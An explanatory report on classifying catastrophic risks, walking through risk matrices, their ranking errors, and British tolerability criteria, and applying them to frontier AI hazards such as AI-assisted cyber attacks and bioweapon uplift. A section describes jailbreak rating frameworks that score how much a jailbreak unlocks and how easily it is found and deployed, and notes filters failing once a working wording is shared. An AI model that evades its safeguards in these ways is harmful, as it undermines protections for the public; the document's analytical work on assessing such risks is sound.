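# Classifying catastrophic AI risks when failures are correlated and severity is hard to bound

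## Hazards, severity, frequency and risk tiers

Risk classification means sorting dangers into a few classes, according to how often they may cause harm and how much harm they may do, and deciding in advance what has to happen in each class. Engineers have long used it for weapons, aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices, mostly because a large project can have hundreds of possible accidents, too many to study equally closely. With a shared scale, staff can see which ones to fix first and which ones need senior approval. More recently, regulators and AI companies have adopted the method for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

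A hazard is a situation or capability that could lead to harm. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), a reprint of the international vocabulary standard ISO 31073, defines a hazard as a "source of potential harm". Ice on a step is a hazard, somebody slipping on it is an event, and the broken wrist is the harm.

Severity is how much harm an event does if it happens, in deaths, injuries or money. Frequency is how often analysts expect the event, normally per year. Frequency is easy to confuse with probability, which the Bureau of Indian Standards defines as a number from 0 to 1. A frequency can be higher than 1, such as three events a year. Official documents often use "likelihood" for both, and some use "probability" to mean a rate. It is safer to keep "probability" for the chance of a single outcome, such as a boiler bursting during its life.

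ISO 31073 defines risk broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". This includes good effects, which suits a company weighing an investment. Safety engineers define risk more narrowly. In the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard for military equipment, it is the combination of a mishap's severity and probability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) also uses the safety sense, on the grounds that protecting human life is the main objective where frontier AI is concerned.

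Expected harm combines frequency and severity into one figure by multiplying an event's frequency by its average severity and summing over every way the harm can happen. A risk matrix keeps the two separate in a grid, with frequency categories along one side and severity categories along the other. Each cell has a risk level, and these levels become risk tiers if an organisation attaches actions or safeguards to them beforehand. An acceptance criterion is the rule for which risks the organisation may run, and under what conditions. Assessors look at a hazard at least twice, once for its inherent risk, before counting safeguards, and once for the residual risk that remains afterwards.

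### One hazard from start to finish

In an invented example, an army depot has a steam boiler with a working life of 25 years and a relief valve that should open when the pressure climbs too high. The hazard is that the valve may stick shut. A useful description covers the whole chain of events, in which the controls fail, the pressure climbs, the valve stays closed, the shell bursts and anyone in the boiler room dies. The valve can also leak, which hurts nobody but shuts down the heating for a day.

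To estimate frequency, suppose maintenance records and the manufacturer's tests indicate that the boiler's pressure rises dangerously once in 50 years and that its valve sticks on one such occasion in 1,000. The boiler then bursts once in 50,000 years, a chance of about 1 in 2,000 over its working life. It leaks once every ten years. For severity, suppose two people work in the room a fifth of the time, so that a burst kills 0.4 people on average, and that rebuilding costs $3 million. A leak costs $20,000.

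Bursts account for all expected deaths, at 0.4 divided by 50,000 a year, or one death in 125,000 years. The expected financial loss is $60 a year from bursts and $2,000 a year from leaks. Someone who considered only money would fix only the leaks.

The depot now has to place both events in the Department of Defense's risk matrix, which has four severity categories. Catastrophic, the highest, covers any event that could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant damage to the environment or a loss of $10 million or more. Negligible, the lowest, covers losses under $100,000 and injuries that cause no lost working days. The burst is Catastrophic because it could kill, and the category depends on the harm an event could do rather than its average, or expected, harm. Its repair bill alone would put it one category lower. The matrix also rates probability. During the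 life of one item, a "Remote" event is unlikely but possible, and a "Probable" event will happen several times. The severity category and probability level together determine the risk tier.

| Event | Frequency | Over 25 years | Severity category | Frequency level | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve leaks | Once in 10 years | Two or three leaks | Negligible | Probable | Medium |
| Boiler bursts, valve only | Once in 50,000 years | 1 chance in 2,000 | Catastrophic | Remote | Serious |
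| Boiler bursts, valve and disc | Once in 50 million years | 1 chance in 2 million | Catastrophic | Improbable | Medium |

Serious is the second-highest of four risk tiers. Before anyone can accept a Serious or High risk, a user representative must formally agree. The depot must also try to reduce the risk, and the Department of Defense ranks the ways of doing so by effectiveness. Designing the hazard out is best, followed by changes to the design, engineered devices, and then alarms. Signs, procedures, training and protective clothing come last, and a programme should avoid relying on them alone for a hazard in the two highest severity categories.

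The depot cannot afford a different heating system, so it fits a bursting disc, a thin metal plate that gives way at a set pressure. If the disc also fails 1 time in 1,000, the boiler bursts once in 50 million years. Over its life that is 1 chance in 2 million, below the one-in-a-million mark that the standard generally associates with the "Improbable" level. The residual risk is therefore Medium. The severity category is unchanged, since a burst would kill as many people as before.

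Some of these results are less certain than the table suggests. Multiplying the two failure rates is correct only if the valve and the disc fail independently, and scale in a shared inlet pipe could block both. The result meets the one-in-a-million threshold by a factor of two, which is a small margin when the inputs are this rough. The inherent risk also depends on which safeguards the figure leaves out, so assessors have to state them. Here, "before safeguards" meant the boiler as delivered, with its valve; without the valve, it would burst once in 50 years. The residual risk may also include hazards that nobody has thought of, as the Bureau of Indian Standards notes in its definition of the term.

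After the depot has accepted the risk, mishap reports or experience with similar boilers may show that it is higher than the engineers thought. The responsible authority then has to accept the risk again at its revised level. The level "Eliminated" is justified only if the steam boiler is removed, regardless of how much training or warning people receive.

### How large, which class, and whether to run it

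The boiler's file records the size of the risk, its class, and whether the depot may run the boiler. The risk is one burst in 50,000 years, with 0.4 deaths on average. Its class is Serious, and the depot may not run the boiler until the people with authority over it have agreed. In everyday talk people confuse the three, usually because they read the class as a decision ("it's only a Medium") or as a measurement. The table should discourage both habits, since a leak every ten years and a fatal explosion once in 50 million years are both classed as Medium.

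The Bureau of Indian Standards distinguishes risk analysis, risk evaluation and risk acceptance. Risk analysis means understanding a risk and determining its level, risk evaluation compares that level with the criteria, and risk acceptance is an "informed decision to take a particular risk". Engineers can do the analysis, but acceptance belongs to whoever has the authority to expose people to the danger and will answer for it. The Department of Defense's general definition of acceptable risk is the risk that the proper authority is willing to accept without further mitigation, and it includes no number. Two commanders could therefore calculate the risk from the same depot boiler correctly and still decide differently about whether to accept it. Better data would improve the estimate, but it could not settle how much risk to accept in exchange for heating the depot.

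AI regulation in Europe follows a similar sequence. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that companies can use to show that they meet the EU AI Act's obligations for the most advanced general-purpose models. A company that signs it commits to identifying a model's risks, analysing each one, and determining whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the company must add safeguards and start again from the first step. It must complete the full process at least once before placing the model on the market, and it may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a safety margin. The margin must allow for tests that missed some of the model's abilities, abilities that improve after the assessment, and safeguards that people get around.

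The boiler is classed by size, but signatories to the chapter define their risk tiers by what the model can do. They must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but including a risk estimate in the tier definition is optional. A model can therefore be placed in a high tier before anyone has a credible figure for the harm it might cause. Ziosi and colleagues describe such capability thresholds as a proxy for risk, and say that safeguards are harder to justify and calibrate without a concrete accident scenario.

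Companies also largely set their own acceptance criteria. Analysts at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, point out that providers choose the level of risk they will tolerate but must fix it beforehand, so they cannot freely adjust it when a launch is near. This constraint is real but modest, because a company may still revise its framework if it records how and why. The rule makes it hard to change the criterion quietly, but it does not ensure that the original criterion was sensible.

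### From a valve to an AI model

Two AI hazards are the hardest to classify under this scheme. One is a large cyber incident, an attack that robs or disables many organisations at once. Ziosi and colleagues describe a simple version, in which criminal groups with moderate resources run a ransomware campaign against small and medium-sized firms, locking their files and demanding payment. The groups use AI to collect email addresses, write malicious software and compose convincing messages. Because AI reduces the skill and time each step takes, such attacks can become more frequent and more successful.

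The other is help with a biological weapon. A model might give someone who wants to make and release a dangerous pathogen knowledge or laboratory advice they would otherwise lack. EU officials quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, count "lowering barriers for the development of chemical or biological weapons" among the risks some general-purpose models could pose.

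The plainest difference between these two hazards and a sticking valve is that an attacker can adapt, by waiting for a holiday weekend, testing a safeguard until it fails, or moving on to a target without one. The Department of Defense defines a mishap as unintentional harm. A frequency scale suits that kind of event because wear and human error occur at roughly the same rate each year, but intent is not that steady. A bursting disc may fail once in 1,000 surges, but a filter on an AI model may hold against every ordinary request and then fail every time once somebody has found the right wording and shared it.

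There is also little loss history. The depot had maintenance records and test results, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that historical data on rare and very severe AI harms are sparse or absent. They mention structured expert judgement as a fallback, and add that its proper use and limits for frontier AI remain underexplored. Cyber incidents are somewhat easier to assess because there are plenty of past attacks to study. But the older attacks happened before attackers had such models to help them, so they are a weak guide to future ones.

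The depot can draw a boundary around the hazard in its boiler room, but a single AI model runs in many places at once, and other firms adapt it for sectors that its developer may never have considered. Ziosi and colleagues include drawing such boundaries among their open problems, because there is no standard way even to list which systems depend on which.

The difficulty with correlation comes from this reuse. Two thousand depots with boilers like the one above can expect about one burst between them in 25 years. Two thousand organisations that rely on the same AI model share its faults, so a flaw in the model, or a trick that defeats its safeguards, can cause no harm for years and then affect all of them in one afternoon. The long-run average may be the same in both cases, but the risks are very different for a government or an insurer that has to handle all the failures at once. An assessor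 who examines one deployment at a time will miss this difference.

The other difficulty is that severity may have no usable limit. A bursting boiler can kill only the people near it, and the depot can count them. Nobody can count in advance who could be harmed by an infection that passes from person to person, or by an attack that spreads through software on which much of an economy depends. Deaths cannot exceed the number of people alive, but that limit is far too high to help anyone choose between classes. The highest category in the military matrix begins at a single death and has no upper limit, so it includes both a boiler explosion that kills one person and a pandemic. Using expected harm instead does not solve the problem, because it requires an average severity, which here depends mostly on guesses about events that have never happened.

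## Frequency and severity matrices and their errors

The boiler's events fell into three of the twenty cells in the Department of Defense's matrix. The standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, builds this matrix in a typical way. It crosses the four severity categories with five probability levels, leaving aside "Eliminated", and gives each combination one of the four risk tiers.

| Severity | Frequent (A) | Probable (B) | Occasional (C) | Remote (D) | Improbable (E) |
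|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | High | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Critical (2) | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium |
| Marginal (3) | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Negligible (4) | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

Marginal covers monetary losses from $100,000 to $1 million and Critical covers those from $1 million to $10 million, so each spans a factor of ten. The 2012 edition raised the dollar thresholds, including the minimum for Catastrophic, but still set no maximum for that category.

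An earlier edition, 882C, gives example numerical bands for the probability levels, reproduced in slides from NDIA, a US defence-industry association. An event is Frequent if its chance is above 1 in 10, Probable down to 1 in 100, Occasional down to 1 in 1,000, Remote down to 1 in a million, and Improbable below that. Probable and Occasional each span a factor of ten, but Remote spans a factor of 1,000.

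Analysts report a hazard's place in the grid as a code, such as 3D for an event of Marginal severity and Remote probability. Some earlier schemes gave each combination a value from 1 to 20, but NDIA notes that the 2012 edition uses the code instead. Because the code pairs a number with a letter, analysts cannot multiply the two, which rules out one of the errors described below. NDIA explains that military programmes must use the published definitions and codes unless the responsible part of the department formally approves a tailored version.

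### Ties and reversals

The best-known criticism of such grids is Tony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Julian Talbot (2018), who defends matrices, lists Cox's objections. The first is that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

A two-by-two matrix shows why the figure is so low. If frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1 and are split at 0.5, hazards above 0.5 on both scales are High, hazards below it on both are Low, and the rest are Medium. A High hazard always has more expected harm than a Low one, because its frequency times severity is above 0.25 and the Low hazard's is below. Comparisons with Medium hazards are less reliable. For example, a Medium hazard with frequency 0.9 and severity 0.4 has an expected harm of 0.36, while a High hazard at 0.55 on both scales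 has only 0.30. If hazards are spread evenly across the grid, the chance that a random pair contains one High and one Low is 2 × ¼ × ¼, or 1 in 8. The remaining pairs either share a tier or have tiers that don't establish which hazard has more expected harm.

Cox calls ties between very different risks "range compression". Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) points out that it affects any scoring technique that replaces quantities with ranges. To see how large the effect can be, suppose a government agency has to rank four events that its matrix classes as "remote", meaning they have between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The matrix defines "catastrophic" as 50 deaths or more, and "critical" is the category just below.

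| Event | Deaths | Frequency per year | Severity category | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory fire | 60 | 0.0002 | Catastrophic | 0.012 |
| Pandemic | 6 million | 0.0002 | Catastrophic | 1,200 |
| Ferry sinking | 60 | 0.00011 | Catastrophic | 0.0066 |
| Warehouse explosion | 40 | 0.0009 | Critical | 0.036 |

The factory fire and the pandemic share a cell, although the pandemic has 100,000 times the expected deaths. If the agency can prevent only one of them, the matrix provides no basis for choosing the pandemic. Narrower frequency bands would not separate them, because their frequencies are identical and they differ only in severity, within a category that has no upper limit.

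The matrix wrongly ranks the ferry above the warehouse explosion. The ferry's 60 deaths are over the agency's line of 50 and the explosion's 40 are under it, but the explosion has more than five times the expected deaths. If the agency moved the line to 40, the two events would tie, even though neither risk had changed.

Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than chance when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe hazards tend to be rarer. Suppose that every hazard on the two-by-two grid has a frequency and severity that add up to 0.75. Two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal, so the hazards with the most expected harm lie around 0.375 on each scale, which is in the Low cell. A hazard at 0.7 and 0.05 has about a quarter as much expected harm but counts as Medium. In fact, every Medium hazard has less expected harm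 than every Low one, so using the matrix to compare a hazard from each tier always gives the wrong answer, while tossing a coin would give the right one half the time.

In real hazards, frequency and severity are less strongly correlated, and a weaker correlation causes less error. But Eight to Late (2009) observes that many situations combine likely, low-impact events with unlikely, high-impact ones. One example is an organisation that worries about both daily fraud attempts and a once-in-a-century attack on its whole network.

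### When the categories become numbers

Many organisations also number their categories and multiply the numbers to get a score. This is a mistake because the numbers are ordinal, meaning that they rank the categories but don't measure the distances between them. Wolters Kluwer, a software and publishing company, finds it in an example matrix in the UK Civil Aviation Authority's safety guidance. The scores there imply that a remote and hazardous event is twice as risky as an improbable and major one, but no measurement supports that ratio.

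Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel showed in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (2014) that multiplying frequency and severity scores can produce arbitrary rankings. The order can depend on how wide the categories are, and even on whether 1 stands for the best case or the worst. Suppose a firm uses five-point scales with 5 as the worst. Slips in the canteen have a frequency of 5 and a severity of 1, so they score 5. Forklift collisions have a frequency of 3 and a severity of 2, so they score 6 and rank as the bigger risk. If the firm reverses its scales so that 1 is the worst, the slips still score 5 (1 × 5), but the collisions score 12 (3 × 4). Lower scores now mean greater risk, so the slips rank as the bigger risk.

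The problem matters in practice because both numbering conventions are in use. The military standard assigns 1 to its worst severity category, while many company matrices assign the worst category the highest number. The military codes avoid the problem because analysts look up the tier in a table. Adding the scores would also avoid it, because reversing the scales subtracts every total from the same constant, which doesn't change how the risks rank.

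According to the Society of Petroleum Engineers, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel narrowed 527 papers in its database to 30 that recommended matrices as best practice and showed one in use. They therefore examined matrices that practitioners had presented as good examples, though only in the oil industry. They also reviewed problems that other researchers had identified. One is centring bias, the tendency to choose middle categories over the ends of a scale, which is a problem when rare and severe events belong at the ends. Another is that people understand the category names differently. Budescu, Broomell and Po found that people's readings of verbal descriptions varied widely even after they had received guidelines on what the words meant.

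These criticisms concern how matrices order risks, not whether organisations that use them have more accidents than similar organisations that use other methods. That comparison would be hard to make for events this rare.

### What better design can repair

Julian Talbot replies that Cox's paper contains only one table of consequences, and that its definitions are poor. Better definitions would reduce disagreement about which category an event belongs in, but they would not have prevented the reversal in the agency's ferry and warehouse case, because every input was exact and the categories themselves caused it.

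Logarithmic bands help more. Suppose each band on both scales spans a factor of ten, and the assessor numbers the bands in order and adds each hazard's two band numbers. Two hazards with the same total then differ in expected harm by less than a factor of 100. If their totals differ by one, the hazard with the lower total may have the greater expected harm, but by less than a factor of ten. If the totals differ by two or more, the ranking is right. Adding works because the band numbers behave like logarithms, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original quantities.

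With severity bands of 10 to 100 deaths, 100 to 1,000 and so on, the pandemic would be five bands above the factory fire. The ferry and the warehouse would share a cell, which is better than being ranked in the wrong order, but another pair on either side of 100 deaths could still be reversed. The guarantee holds only if every band has an upper and a lower limit, so it fails when the top category has no upper limit. A Remote level that spans a factor of 1,000 also weakens it.

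Cox proposed design rules, which Eight to Late's *Visualising content and context using issue maps* (2009) summarises. Weak consistency requires every risk in the highest tier to be larger than every risk in the lowest. Consistent colouring requires risks of equal size to be in the same tier, as far as possible. Betweenness requires that a small change in frequency or severity never move a risk straight from the lowest tier to the highest. The two-by-two grid satisfies weak consistency but fails betweenness, because a hazard near the centre can jump from Low to High if both its values rise slightly. Adding a third band to each scale can create a buffer at the centre.

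The military matrix satisfies weak consistency, at least for monetary losses under 882C's bands. The largest expected loss in the Low tier is just under $1,000, from an event with a 1 in 100 chance of costing $100,000, and the smallest in the High tier is $10,000. The ranking is much less reliable in the middle of the grid. A 1 in 500,000 chance of losing $10 million is rated Serious, with an expected loss of $20, while an even chance of losing $80,000 is rated only Medium, with an expected loss of $40,000.

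Some engineers would not call that an error. A commander may reasonably care more about losing an aircraft than about many small repair bills with a higher total, and a matrix can reflect that preference by giving severe events higher tiers. This is a good argument in the aircraft case, but it does not justify the tie between the fire and the pandemic, because anyone especially averse to very large losses would want those two further apart than their expected deaths put them. It is also a weak reason to rank 60 deaths above 40 when the 40 are eight times as likely.

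Talbot recommends matrices for two modest uses, getting timely results in a workshop and presenting data. A team with 300 hazards and time to study 40 can use a matrix as a screen. Errors among the top hazards matter little if the team will study each of them anyway, but it must not set aside a very large risk. That can happen when the top severity category has no ceiling. The boiler with its bursting disc is in the Improbable and Catastrophic cell, which is rated Medium. An equally unlikely event that killed 6 million people would be in the same cell and get the same rating. Even a crude screen needs a rule that takes such events out of the grid for separate study. Limits on tolerable risk, which other industries set in numbers, are one way to write that rule.

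### The military matrix applied to language models

In 2022 Heidy Khlaaf and four colleagues adapted the military standard to language models that write code. Khlaaf (2023) extended the approach to general-purpose models in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. The severity categories keep the military structure and add new kinds of harm.

| Category | Harm to people | Damage to the environment | Loss of assets |
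|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability or "direct harm" | Significant and irreversible | Significant |
| Critical | Incitement, manipulation, radicalisation or discrimination that may cause mental or physical harm; serious errors affecting many people | Significant but reversible | Considerable |
| Major | Injury, or serious errors affecting a few people | Reversible | Moderate |
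| Minor | Injury or serious errors with no long-term harm | Minimal | Negligible |

The Catastrophic row adds "direct harm" and the other three add serious errors, but the biggest change is in the Critical row, which now includes radicalisation because a language model, unlike an aircraft, can harm people through what they read. The table also drops the dollar figures, which makes it less precise than the matrix it is based on. One assessor may call a loss "significant" when another would call it "considerable", which is the kind of ambiguity Cox objected to. "Direct harm" is also vague, because it covers a cut finger even though the table lists injuries two categories lower. Catastrophic again starts at one death and has no upper limit, so the factory fire and the pandemic would still share a cell.

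Khlaaf's grid gives each cell a code, such as 2B, but no tier, so it is harder to judge whether the scheme avoids reversals. An organisation that used the grid would have to add its own tiers, and these could create reversals.

Khlaaf leaves the frequency estimates out of scope, for a reason that also applies to many other schemes for AI. Hardware parts fail at random, so engineers can measure how often. Software failures are systematic, meaning that the same flaw produces the same failure whenever the same conditions recur, and only a change to the design removes it. Machine learning adds another difficulty, because the design determines how a model learns but not what it learns. For a related reason, *MIL-STD-882E* classifies functions in ordinary software by how much control they have over the system rather than by how likely they are to fail.

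Khlaaf's illustrations show the lack of a method. One, about biased output, defines "Occasional" as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, a range that includes all of 882C's separate Probable band. Another, about a skin-cancer classifier whose training data underrepresent some groups of patients, assigns the code 2B, meaning Critical and Probable, without a calculation to support the B. Khlaaf offers these as examples of how to fill in the form, so it would be unfair to read them as estimates, but they show that someone can complete the form without an estimate.

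Khlaaf proposes narrowing the assessment by giving each intended use of a model an operational design domain. This idea, taken from self-driving cars, describes the conditions in which the system should work, including its users, its data and the people it affects. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators certify particular aircraft designs rather than "vehicles" in general. A hospital has a better chance of estimating how often one diagnostic tool will miss a tumour than a developer has of estimating how often a general model will cause harm of any kind. However, every use then needs its own assessment, and a fault in the underlying model appears in each one as a separate small risk.

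Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, borrow the same four severity labels for AI agents that do audit work. They call a failure Catastrophic if it compromises the whole process and automated work has to stop, even if nobody is hurt. They tested the scheme on 120 synthetic bundles of documents with deliberately planted errors. Fixed rules sent 10,210 Marginal findings to automatic tracking and 243 Critical ones to human reviewers, cutting the reviewers' load by a factor of about 43. A matrix's errors ought to do the least damage when it is used for screening, as it was here. But the monitoring results for documents with planted errors were indistinguishable from those for clean documents, so the test is better evidence of labour saved than of whether the right problems reached the reviewers.

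### Scores for jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets around its safeguards. In late 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which covers jailbreaks that help with cyber attacks. Kumari's *Explained* reports that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* adds that the Forum advises against relying on the ratings in the meantime. An assessor gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3, two for severity and two for likelihood.

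| Score | Part of | What 0 means | What 3 means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Severity | No improvement on existing models and tools | About as capable as a model with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | Severity | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyber attack |
| Ease of deployment | Likelihood | Needs an expert to steer the model | Lets a novice automate an attack with little effort |
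| Ease of discovery | Likelihood | Needs great expense, privileged access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The assessor then adds the scores to get a rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts for more than the other three because it also sets a floor and a ceiling for the rating. A zero means that ordinary security practices and platform policies should deal with the jailbreak, not that it is harmless.

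The severity scores here describe what a model can do after a jailbreak, and the likelihood scores describe how easy the jailbreak is to find and use. Neither score measures deaths, financial losses or attacks per year, so the total cannot be checked against expected harm as the ferry's ranking could. The design still shows which of the known errors it is prone to.

Because the Forum adds its scores, the ranking does not depend on which end of the scale the numbering starts from, so the canteen and forklift reversal cannot occur. But adding is right only if one step is worth about the same on every scale. When a jailbreak that only a specialist team could find becomes public, the number of people able to use it may grow many thousandfold. Extending a jailbreak to a second kind of attack may make it only somewhat more useful. If both changes add the same number of points, the total will understate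 the first or overstate the second.

Anthropic published an early draft of a similar scale in July 2026, also built on four summed scores. Each final level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding the scores can achieve this only if a point on any of the four scales multiplies the danger by roughly the same factor, which verbal definitions do not establish.

Range compression is unavoidable with so few numbers. Four scores from 0 to 3 allow 256 combinations but only 13 totals, and 44 of the combinations add up to 6. One of these is a jailbreak with the top scores for gain and scope and zeros for ease of deployment and ease of discovery, which would give a single well-funded group nearly everything the model can do. Another has a gain of 1, a scope of 0, a deployment score of 2 and a discovery score of 3, and would give almost anyone a little help with one task.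 The Forum's floor and ceiling address such cases by preventing a large gain from getting a very low rating and a small gain from getting a very high one. These limits serve roughly the same purpose as Cox's weak consistency, which is to protect the two ends of the scale, and how well they do so depends on how tight they are.

Anthropic's draft uses a different safeguard, in which the sum sets a minimum level that assessors may raise but never lower. They may raise it, for example, when a jailbreak has no quick fix or becomes more dangerous when combined with others. This guards against ratings that are too low, but it requires more judgement and probably reduces agreement between assessors.

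Both schemes measure capability gain against the tools attackers already have, so the baseline changes as those tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it then, before other tools could, the gain would have been large. Finding it today scores zero, because every scanner detects it. This makes sense for a developer deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it makes ratings from different years hard to compare. A fall in the average rating could mean that safeguards had improved, or that attackers had acquired better tools elsewhere.

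In 2023, Khlaaf objected more broadly to using security scores for AI, including the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates software flaws. Tom's Hardware compares the Forum's framework to this system. Khlaaf argued that such scores are subjective and that they rate individual vulnerabilities without examining the design of the whole system. The second point is less of a problem for the Forum's purpose, which is to rank individual flaws for repair. It becomes serious if a company treats a list of low-rated jailbreaks as evidence that a model is safe to release.

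The top score for capability gain has the same weakness as the military matrix's top category. A jailbreak gets this score if the jailbroken model performs about as well as one with no safeguards, and that standard rises with every more capable model. Jailbreaks of two models could both score 3 for gain even if one model can disrupt a single company's network and the other can disrupt a national power grid. If their other scores were equal, they would receive the same rating, and the developer would need another estimate of harm to decide which to fix first.

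## Acceptance criteria in aviation, nuclear power and industrial safety

The US Department of Defense sets no numerical criterion for acceptable risk and leaves the decision to the proper authority. Regulators of chemical plants, aircraft and reactors publish numerical criteria, along with rules for cases where the numbers alone are not enough to decide.

### Three regions of risk

*Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) explains how Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) decides which risks from work are tolerable. The approach began with nuclear power. In 1986, after the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE published them in 1988 and later extended them to other work hazards. The concept is still central to the decisions of the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR).

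The scheme has three regions. If a risk is unacceptable, HSE rules out the activity whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or has exceptional reasons to continue. A broadly acceptable risk is about as small as the ones people ignore in daily life, and HSE usually asks for no further action. The tolerable region lies between these two. People put up with a risk there for benefits such as jobs or electricity, on the understanding that the operator keeps it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) and reviews it from time to time. A risk can be tolerable even if some of the people exposed to it would not agree to run it.

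HSE puts the upper boundary for the yearly risk of death at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. The lower boundary is 1 in a million for both. For comparison, a person's yearly risk of dying from any cause, averaged over a lifetime, is about 1 in 100.

In the tolerable region, an operator must adopt a further safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, values preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices. It multiplies the benefit by a "proportion factor", which is at least 1 and rises with the risk. Suppose a £500,000 wall around a storage tank would prevent 0.002 expected deaths a year for 25 years, or 0.05 in total, a benefit of £82,500. With a factor of 10, the firm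 must build the wall because it has to spend up to £825,000, but a factor of 2 lowers that limit to £165,000 and the wall is not required.

The choice of factor therefore decides the case, but HSE admitted that it had not settled how the factor should change with risk, though it had seen a suggested maximum of 10. Operators also have to count any danger that a measure transfers to other people. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* gives the example of a firm that replaces bulk storage with drums, which protects the neighbours but endangers the staff who change the drums.

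HSE says that the numerical limits "rarely bite" in practice, because most British industries do much better than the limits require. In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death was 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 12,984 in farming, forestry and related work. Domestic gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year, which is below the lower boundary, but the regulator still took action against landlords who skipped safety checks, because the danger fell on their tenants. Operators must also meet their industry's standards of good practice, whatever their risk estimate is.

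The figures are therefore a poor choice to adopt on their own. HSE says the framework informs its own decisions and is not guidance for the firms it regulates, but Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues note in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that industry uses the 2001 document widely. A company that adopts the 1-in-10,000 limit but leaves out good practice and the search for further measures has taken the weakest part of the framework. In June 2025 HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the framework's principles. HSE is still developing its approach to AI.

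When there is good reason to think that serious harm could occur, but nobody can evaluate the possible outcomes with enough confidence, the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) constructs credible scenarios and regulates as if they could happen. For instance, it may assume that a suspected carcinogen does cause cancer. HSE also distinguishes uncertainty, where analysts know the relevant factors but not their size, from ignorance, where they have missed a factor entirely. Better statistics can reduce uncertainty, but addressing ignorance requires a wider range of experts and more openness to outside challenge.

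### Accidents that kill many people at once

A limit on individual risk does not account for how many people die at once. Suppose 10,000 people live near a plant and each has a 1-in-a-million chance of dying from it every year. On average, the plant could kill one of them every century, or all of them together once in a million years. Each resident's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same in both cases.

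Regulators therefore also look at societal risk, usually with an F-N curve, which shows the frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. HSE proposes a limit at one point on the curve, where an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This limit comes from a political judgement about one place, Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames. Parliament debated the danger from its installations, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE applies the limit directly only to major industrial installations and warns that it may not suit a burst dam or a crush at a stadium.

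The limit applies to a whole site, pipeline or railway line. If a company could assess ten storage tanks separately, each could use up the full allowance, giving the site ten times the permitted risk.

To extend the criterion from a single point to an accident that kills 5,000, the regulator has to draw a line through the point and choose its slope. On a graph with logarithmic scales, a slope of −1 means that an accident with ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer, so frequency multiplied by deaths stays constant, here at 0.01. HSE assumed this slope for chemical sites. A slope of −2 means that the larger accident must be a hundred times rarer, and the Netherlands has used this slope in its guideline for dangerous installations.

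| Deaths, at least | Yearly limit, slope −1 | Yearly limit, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |
| 8 billion | 1.25 in a trillion | About 8 in 10²¹ |

The last two rows are only an illustration, far outside the range for which HSE intended its rule. On the gentler line, an event that killed everyone alive would have to be rarer than once in 800 billion years, nearly 60 times the age of the universe. Nobody could show that an activity met this limit, because even a one-in-a-million chance of a serious mistake in the analysis would be far larger than the limit itself. Taken literally, the extended line would forbid any activity with a credible route to such an event.

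Even so, a line of this kind separates events that the government agency's matrix ranked equally or in the wrong order. If the line has a slope of −1, the pandemic exceeds the limit by a factor of 120,000 and the factory fire by a factor of 1.2. The warehouse explosion exceeds it by a factor of 3.6, while the ferry sinking is within the limit. This ranks the events by expected deaths, because frequency times deaths is the same at every point on the line.

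A slope steeper than −1 builds in extra aversion to large accidents, and it is disputed whether this is justified. A disaster can overwhelm hospitals, empty a town and destroy trust in the regulator, so 1,000 deaths in one accident may do more harm than 1,000 separate deaths. HSE gives more weight to consequences when a hazard could cause a major explosion in a built-up area or affect future generations. The objection to extra aversion is that each death is equally bad for the person who dies. If a regulator could save ten people from scattered accidents or an expected five from a possible disaster at the same cost, extra aversion could lead it to choose the five. HSE reported that research had questioned explicit aversion to scale, and it preferred that inspectors be guided by expected deaths.

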